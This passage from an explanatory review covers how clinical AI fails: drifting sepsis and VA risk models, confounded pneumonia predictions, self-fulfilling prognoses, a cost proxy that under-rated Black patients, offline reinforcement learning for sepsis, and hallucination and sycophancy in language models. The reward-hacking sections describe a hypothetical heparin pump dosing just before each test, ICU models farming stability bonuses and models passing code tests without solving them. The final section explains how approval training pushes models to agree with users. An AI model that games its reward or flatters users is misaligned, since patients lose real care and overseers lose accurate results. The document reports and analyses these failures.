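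By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### When the same hospital changes

A model can also become less accurate while it stays in the same health system. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides healthcare to US military veterans, uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of it to the records of more than five million veterans a year. Of the patients flagged in 2016 because their scores were in the top 10%, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. The researchers estimated that false positives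 had risen by 18,288.

Almost nothing changed between 2016 and 2018. The decline came mostly with the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans had fewer office visits and more remote ones, and the share who were admitted to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

That fall in the outcome rate seems to account for nearly all of the decline. The threshold always flags a tenth of veterans, and in both years the flagged group contained about 48% of those who went on to have a bad outcome. If the outcome becomes a fifth rarer and everything else stays the same, the share of correct flags has to fall from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The model still ranked veterans about as well as before, with a stable AUC.

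This matters because people act on flags. The VA tracks how many high-risk veterans see a palliative care team, which treats symptoms and helps patients plan for serious illness. Among flagged veterans who had such a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020. A manager who watched only the AUC or overall accuracy would have missed this rise.

Challen and colleagues describe the same effect in a model for sudden kidney injury, which gave more false positives as the condition became less common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a later study of kidney injury in which performance drifted unevenly and updating the model helped.

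### What general remedies can do

Machine learning researchers have developed several responses to distribution shift that are not specific to medicine. The simplest is local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. A silent trial of the first Epic model, with the scores hidden from staff, would probably have revealed its faults at any large hospital. Local validation is harder for small hospitals because they have fewer sepsis patients to test on. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the site with the lowest rate in the 2026 study, 1.8% of visits and stays involved sepsis. A hospital with the same rate and 2,000 visits and stays to test would have about 36 with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 76%.

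When validation reveals a problem, the hospital can recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibrating for small, frequent shifts and fully retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration helps if doctors act when the predicted probability reaches a fixed level, such as 10%. It would do little for the VA, which flags patients by rank, because the same veterans would stay at the top. Leaving out the inputs that had shifted didn't help at the VA.

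Other remedies are meant to catch individual cases that the model can't handle. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a knee scan distorted by metal from an earlier operation, which the software should recognise as unfamiliar and pass to a person. They add that passing on too many cases leads to alarm fatigue, where staff stop responding. Such detectors also examine one patient at a time, so they would have missed most of the VA's problem. A veteran in 2020 could look ordinary but belong to a population in which the outcome had become rarer.

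A model can abstain if it detects that it lacks a sound basis for a prediction. For its newer model, Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. At the four sites, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis before the scores were considered usable. Abstaining spares those patients a misleading low score, but someone else then has to help them, as when a chatbot refuses a request. Hospitals with slower laboratories will have more such patients.

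The remedies carry over to medicine to the extent that a hospital has the cases and staff to apply them. But validation, recalibration and retraining all rely on the assumption that recorded outcomes reflect patients' true risk, which is often false in medicine.

### The model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings people could not inspect. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

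Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the model's rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

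Neither more data from the same hospitals nor a test on new patients would have corrected the rule, because both would have shown the same pattern. The prediction was accurate because patients with asthma got intensive care. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future deaths would want the model to include the rule. The error appears only when someone uses the prediction to decide whether these patients get that care.

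The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected it because they couldn't know what else it had learned, and chose a simpler model whose asthma weight they could change by hand. Their caution looks justified, because when Caruana and colleagues later applied a more accurate but still readable method to records of 14,199 patients, it found the asthma pattern again and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspected that these two patterns had the same explanation as the asthma one.

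Deleting suspicious inputs does not reliably fix the problem. The 46 items in the pneumonia data included wheezing, which a model could use as a substitute if the asthma entry were removed. Caruana recommends keeping such inputs in the model, where experts can see and edit their effect.

Medical records partly reflect what doctors thought, even in the laboratory results. In the same data, patients without a recorded result for one kidney test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

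### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The asthma model was never used on patients, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what can happen when such a model is. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer to ease the disease. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients who were benefiting from it.

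A hypothetical example shows why this harm might go unnoticed. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. While everyone receives radiotherapy, the model separates survivors from the rest with an AUC of 0.60. If the hospital then follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

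Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whether or not the model was originally accurate. Conversely, a model that directs treatment to high-risk patients and saves many of them may look worse afterwards, because their outcomes are now closer to those of low-risk patients. A hospital that judges models by AUC alone could therefore keep a harmful model and switch off a helpful one.

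Calibration is not a safer guide. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on past records and remains so once doctors use it, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes have made no difference to the outcome. If a model improves outcomes by changing treatment, its calibration should therefore get worse.

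The proofs assume a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers used simulated data, so their results show that the danger exists but not how often it occurs. The elements of this scenario are realistic, though. In small cell lung cancer, doctors already use prognostic scores to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

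Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. Without ECMO, these patients die. The next version of the model is trained on data that include these deaths, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital will not find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

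### A model that stops flagging the patients it helps

A loop can also run the other way, when treatment prevents what the model predicted. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without early treatment. The treatment prevents half of these cases, so 150 patients deteriorate and the measured rate falls from 30% to 15%. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, which don't show that the alert led to the treatment. The new version estimates the risk of similar patients at 15%, below the alert threshold of 20%, so it stops flagging them. They go without early treatment, and the rate returns to 30%.

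| Model version | Patients in its training records | Estimated risk | Alert at 20%? | Then deteriorate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Untreated | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| Second | Treated after alerts | 15% | No | 300 |
| Third | Untreated again | 30% | Yes | 150 |

Under every second version, 150 patients deteriorate even though the hospital knew how to prevent it. Each version's estimate matches its own training records, so an engineer who checks the software will find no fault in it. Training on all past records instead of only the latest would only delay the problem. With batches of equal size, the estimate would fall to 22.5%, then 20%, then 18.75%, and the alerts would stop.

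The loop starts only if the threshold lies between the treated and the untreated risk. In this example, the treatment must prevent more than a third of cases for the loop to start. If it prevented a quarter, the measured rate would be 22.5%, still above the threshold, and the alerts would continue. Better treatments are therefore more likely to start the loop, which is why Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a victim of its own success. In a similar case they describe, doctors give fluids and a steroid after a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The patient's blood pressure stays stable, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

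Alerts can also change patient records in ways that make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which suggests that the effect was small, although the sites had already been using alerts from the old version, which could have had the same effect.

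### Banks, traffic and police patrols

Predictions also change outcomes outside medicine. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its main example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take. A crime forecast may lead police to send patrols that deter crime, much as a clinical alert may lead a nurse to step in and prevent a patient's deterioration.

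Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model. Perdomo and colleagues study the case where the data change because people act on the model. They call a model "performatively stable" if it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining will settle on such a model if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

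The hospital in the invented example does not meet the second condition. When the estimate falls from just above 20% to just below it, all 1,000 patients lose their treatment at once. No estimate can be stable, because any estimate of 20% or more leads to treatment and a rate of 15%, while any lower estimate leads to no treatment and a rate of 30%.

Now suppose that doctors treat a larger share of the patients as the estimate rises, from none at 0% to all of them at 30%. If the estimate is *p*, the measured rate will be 30% − *p*/2. Starting from an estimate of 30%, repeated retraining gives 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, and settles at 20%. The estimate then matches the measured rate, but doctors treat only two-thirds of the patients, and 200 deteriorate, compared with 150 if everyone were treated.

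Predictions can therefore be stable while care gets worse, and the theory was not designed to rule this out. Perdomo and colleagues also define an optimal model, which accounts for its own influence, but "optimal" means that its prediction errors are the smallest. A hospital mainly needs to know whether introducing a model would do good or harm. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework can't express this, because it doesn't cover the case in which nobody uses a model.

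### What randomisation can settle, and when it is unethical

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps patients is a cluster-randomised trial, which both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. The hospital randomly assigns some wards or clinicians to use the model and others to work without it, then compares patient outcomes. In the invented example, 15% of flagged patients would deteriorate on wards with the model, compared with 30% of similar patients on wards without it. The trial would show this benefit even though the model seemed to overestimate risk on the wards that used it. The developer could also retrain the model on the trial's new records of patients who had not received the early treatment.

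A trial of this kind also avoids the weakness of before-and-after comparisons such as the Rutgers Health study of the Epic Deterioration Index.

Whether randomisation is ethical depends on what the hospital randomises. A hospital would have to deny intensive care to some pneumonia patients with asthma to measure their untreated risk, and no ethics committee should allow that when doctors already believe the care saves lives. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical for this reason. Randomising access to a new prediction is easier to defend because patients on wards without the model still receive ordinary care, and nobody yet knows whether the model helps. The developers still need some assurance that the model is safe to try. The pneumonia researchers kept their neural network out of a planned trial because they couldn't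 rule out other errors like the one about asthma.

Once a trial has shown that a model saves lives, it also becomes hard to justify a control group that goes without it, and there are then too few untreated patients to compare later versions against. In the 2026 sepsis study, the researchers would have liked to run both versions side by side without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on those alerts for patient care. Trials can also take years, and by the time they finish, the patients and their treatment may have changed again.

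Another option is a model that estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Such a model would put the invented patients at 30% without early treatment and 15% with it, and the hospital would apply its threshold to the first number. It is hard to learn both numbers from ordinary records. Doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker, often for reasons they don't write down, so a simple comparison can make a good treatment look harmful. And if every flagged patient gets the treatment, there are no recent untreated ones to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, but concedes that this leaves the model with less data.

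A bank can lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, losing money if they default. To run the same test, a hospital would have to withhold a treatment that works from a random sample of high-risk patients. Distribution shift and performative prediction have the same causes in medicine as in other industries, but this limit on experiments makes performative prediction much harder to correct in medicine. The harm is also greater, since a patient may lose effective treatment because of an error that the records appear to confirm. A hospital that checks its own results has a fair chance of catching an ordinary shift, but monitoring accuracy is unlikely to reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prediction, because accuracy may improve as patients do worse.

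## Systems that pursue the wrong target

Some models predict things that matter directly to patients, such as sepsis or death. But developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the system on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with it. For example, they may use medical spending as a proxy for illness, or good blood test results as a proxy for good treatment. The system may then do well on the proxy while patients do badly. A proxy can be misleading from the start or become misleading once a system starts acting on it.

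### Spending in place of illness

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, in the form of dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Because the extra care is expensive, health systems wanted to offer it to the patients who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

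Nobody had data on how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assumed that patients with the greatest medical needs would benefit most, so the task became predicting need. Need has no single measure, but insurers record what each patient costs. The developer therefore trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. Each substitution was reasonable on its own. Sicker patients do cost more on average, and health systems ran the programme partly to save money.

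The algorithm did not use race as an input. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate Black patients, on average, as needing less help than equally ill White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations for the gap in costs, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination.

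The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

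Checking how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about right for both groups. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

To find out how much the target mattered, they trained three new models that differed only in the outcome each predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

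| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. The share is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate in advance.

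The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a version that used the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had done little to correct the bias. They saw information from patients' records alongside the scores and helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been picked.

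The same mistake occurs outside healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues mention police forecasts of recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely officers watch a group, and hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings.

### A pump that doses for the test

The cost algorithm did what its developer asked, but costs were the wrong target. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not foresee. Challen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical automatic pump for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little heparin leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause bleeding, so staff regularly test how long the blood takes to clot. If the designers reward the pump for test results in the right range, it might learn to give a burst of heparin just before each test.

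Suppose staff test the blood every six hours, and each burst keeps it in range for 90 minutes. All four daily results would then be in range, but the patient would spend 18 of the 24 hours without enough protection against clots.

The test was a good proxy while nurses set the dose, because they had no reason to time doses to suit it. Years of old test results would not reveal the problem, whereas the flaw in the cost algorithm was in the records all along. Testing at random times would prevent the system from timing doses to suit the test. More frequent tests would also help, but each one costs money and takes blood from a patient.

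The same pump could also do harm without gaming its reward. If the reward depends only on clotting, the pump may keep to an infusion schedule that delays the patient's other medicines, which is a negative side effect. A pump that keeps learning while it treats patients might also try a dangerously large dose to bring a patient into range quickly, which is unsafe exploration.

Reward hacking in medicine is no longer only hypothetical. *medR* (2026) reports it in models that learn from intensive care records when to use ventilators and kidney support. Because survival is known only at the end, developers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as a bonus for keeping a patient stable. Some models learned to collect these bonuses by recommending treatment that kept patients safe without getting them better. The remedy in *medR* is to reward improvement. If Φ is a score for the patient's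 condition, each step earns

γ × Φ(next) − Φ(now),

where γ is a number usually just below 1. A patient whose condition stays the same then earns the model nothing, and a further penalty grows with time. These results come from old records, so nobody received the treatment.

Researchers outside medicine study the same fault. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests a general remedy on several tasks, including traffic control and blood glucose control. In the glucose task, the proxy is the patient's treatment cost and the true goal is to reduce health risk. Another task simulates language model training, with a small model grading answers in place of a much stronger one. Current general-purpose models also take shortcuts in training, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem.

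### The AI Clinician

A developer can avoid unsafe exploration by training a system only on records of past treatment. The best-known attempt in medicine is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, but disagree about how much to give and when.

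The system uses reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the choices leading to the highest total reward. It learned from data on 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups, called states, using measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. In each state the system chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its public code. In *Trajectory Inspection*, they describe the reward as 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the recommended doses for every state.

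The developers chose survival over the usual proxies, such as blood pressure, urine output and oxygen levels, because treatments that improve these in the short term can reduce long-term survival (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Even survival may be the wrong target for some patients. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a long illness. If every such death counts as a failure in training, a system will tend to recommend aggressive treatment for people who might prefer comfort care.

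### Why old records are a poor test

The developers could not simply try the policy on patients, so they used past records to estimate how patients would have fared under it. The estimate favoured the AI Clinician over the doctors. A common way to make such estimates gives each past patient a weight, found by multiplying this ratio across all the decisions in the patient's stay:

(probability that the policy chooses the recorded action) ÷ (probability that doctors choose it)

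If a policy always recommends one action in a given state, the numerator of the ratio is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise. One disagreement therefore removes the patient from the estimate. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used data from 19,275 sepsis patients, with an average of 13 decisions per patient. If doctors agreed with a policy on half of these decisions, only two or three patients would have received treatment that matched it throughout. With 80% agreement, about 1,060 would have.

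Patients whose treatment matched the policy being tested may also be unusual. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of never giving intravenous fluids or vasopressors often scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this estimate counts only patients who received neither treatment, and that these patients were the healthiest. They added that the same flaw can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply answers this criticism, but it also confirms that the method can make a terrible policy look good.

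Gottesman and colleagues trained similar policies and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had almost never been tried on them, looked better. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers sorted the same records into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the old one only 26% of the time.

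The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent such advice by limiting the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. It was rarer in the other 237, and Ji and colleagues found some odd advice in their reconstruction. In one state, most readings were normal and doctors usually gave 30 ml of fluid, just enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. One patient in this state was a woman recovering well from heart surgery, whose doctors were removing excess fluid.

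Some errors would remain even with more records. Doctors stop vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when they and the family choose comfort care only. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that records often have no label to distinguish the two. A policy may therefore learn from dying patients to withdraw the drug from someone who still needs it, and the standard measure of error does not reveal this.

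In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a later UK study to evaluate it passively in working hospitals. *ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 model for timing another sepsis drug, vasopressin. The model was projected to reduce the odds of death by 19% among more than 14,000 patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still lists the absence of randomised trials as a major barrier to using AI clinicians.

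### Writing safety limits into the system

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied a method from the safety engineering of autonomous systems to the AI Clinician. With help from expert clinicians, they defined four dangerous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made each one when the situation arose.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
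|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

They then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points for each dangerous decision in the training records, and retrained the system. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. The original system had already achieved more than half of that reduction. The penalties removed another 1,150 dangerous decisions, or about 6% of the original system's total.

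So many dangerous decisions remain partly because an expected benefit can outweigh a penalty. Survival scores 200 points more than death, so a dangerous decision with a 30-point penalty can still score higher overall if it seems to raise the chance of survival by more than about 15 percentage points. With so few comparable patients in the records, that apparent gain may be an error. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against relying only on large penalties to prevent unacceptable treatment, "because optimization can trade them away". The alternative is a hard limit, which the system can't exceed whatever the expected benefit.

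Hard limits work better for a maximum heparin dose than for sepsis. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and a doctor who keeps it that high would break one of the four rules. Doctors also left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, so it is unlikely that every case was a mistake. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were close to death or were otherwise fairly well. A system with hard limits would therefore need to let doctors make exceptions.

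The study did not assess whether fewer dangerous decisions would mean fewer deaths. It reports that the penalties reduced performance only slightly, with the system's estimated value falling from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. If these figures are on the original scale, 99.5 means almost everyone survives and 0 means half die. The actual death rate in the AI Clinician's training records was about 22%, so the estimates look unreliable.

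Written safety limits carry over to medicine as a method, but deciding what the limits should be is harder. Engineers can crash a simulated car thousands of times to find out where its limits should be. Festor and colleagues had no good simulator for sepsis and no expert consensus on the right treatment. They also left out many known hazards, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure. Developers can at least test how much a system's advice depends on their choice of reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats a large change in advice after a small change in reward as evidence that they have not specified the goal properly, however well one version scores.

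### Targets set by payment

Dose limits would not have fixed the cost algorithm, because none of its scores was dangerous in itself. It needed a better target, and organisations that pay for care, or are paid for it, have their own reasons for choosing a target. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted costs. A hospital that rewards short stays may likewise get a system that sends patients home too early.

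Official quality measures can have a similar effect. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses a measure called SEP-1 to judge hospitals' sepsis care. It requires a set of tests and treatments within fixed times, and one late blood test or missing note counts as failure even if the care was good. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a monitoring system in five emergency departments that raised compliance from 68.4% to 78.3%. Either faster treatment or better paperwork could explain such a rise. Few of the studies the paper covers link sepsis AI to lower mortality, and those that do were not randomised.

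AI scribes could raise a similar problem. If a hospital chose or adjusted one to increase revenue, the scribe's notes might list more billable diagnoses without containing anything false. Those diagnoses would then appear in the insurance claims that other algorithms use to estimate a patient's needs. Insurers have the opposite incentive, to spend less on care. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families accused UnitedHealth of ending payment for nursing care too early, based on a model's estimate of how long patients would need it. The company denies that the model decides coverage. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that the model exploited a flaw in its objective.

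This difference affects who can fix the problem. If a heparin pump timed its doses to the test, its designers would want to correct it and could do so by changing the test or the reward. An insurer that profits from refusing care may be satisfied with a system that refuses too much. Alignment research helps developers make a system do what they intend, so it offers little protection to a patient whose interests they left out. That patient depends on regulators, courts and outside researchers, who need access to the system's target as well as its results. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the cost algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which companies usually keep private.

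Badly chosen proxies and reward hacking have the same causes in medicine as elsewhere, although the true goal is harder to measure when patients want different things from treatment. The harm ranges from a missed place in a care programme to a fatal dose. A hospital that checks only the measure the system was trained on is unlikely to catch either fault. It is much more likely to do so if it also compares the results with something the system was not trained to predict or improve, as the researchers did when they compared the cost scores with patients' illnesses.

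## Language models: false statements, agreement with the user and safety training

Language models learn from proxies too. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, so it does well when its output resembles that text, whether or not the output is true. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. An answer can do well by both measures and still be wrong, or just tell a patient what he already believes.

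### Why a language model states falsehoods fluently

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, picking one and repeating. If thousands of documents give the same dose for a common painkiller, the right number will be by far the most probable. For a rare drug, several numbers may be about equally probable, and the model will write one of them in the same confident prose. It can't look up the dose unless a developer has connected it to a search tool. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations.

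Better training reduces these errors but may not remove them. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites a result by Kalai and Vempala that hallucinations follow from good calibration. If the training text mentions an obscure fact only once, or never, a well-calibrated model should spread its probability over several plausible answers, so it will often be wrong if it has to give one. It could avoid this by saying that it doesn't know, but many tests discourage that. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. Deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. Net benefit gives a false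 positive the same weight.

A false statement can also start with the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Physicians checked the cases. The researchers gave them to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Across 5,400 answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the settings. The lead author said that the chatbots "not only repeated the misinformation but often expanded on it" (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

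A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered their average rate across the models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference, possibly because the invented detail had already made the false answer the most probable one.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, which adopted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A warning prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently spot most of the invented details when told to look for them, but by default it accepted the case as given. A warning might also make a model doubt real but unusual findings, so a hospital that uses such a prompt should measure that effect too.

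False details like these could reach a clinical model through a typing error or a sentence copied into the wrong record, and the style of the record may make the model more likely to accept them. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. Some of the prompts were real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted by the researchers. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the models were especially likely to accept a false claim when it was written in authoritative clinical prose.

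These rates come from questions designed to trap the models, so they don't show how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five older models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that does not exist. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the others involved references that the researchers could not verify. The researchers devised the severity categories themselves, but it is clearly useful to separate a bad reference from an invented treatment. The models' overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of clinically important errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, so a hospital that chose a model by its overall rate would mostly be selecting for better references.

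Hallucination rates are much lower when a model only has to summarise a text it is given. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That is still a lot for an AI scribe, because if errors were independent, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one.

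### Why training on approval encourages agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes in large part from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which people compare answers. A second model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a reward *r*, usually by assuming that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

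Suppose that 60% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. The agreeable answer then gets a reward about 0.41 higher. The developer trains the language model to get higher rewards, with a penalty of weight β for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β). If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, it will now agree about 98% of the time. A slight preference among the people who compare answers can therefore make the model agree almost every time. In medicine the preference may be stronger, because someone without medical training often can't tell that the agreeable answer is wrong.

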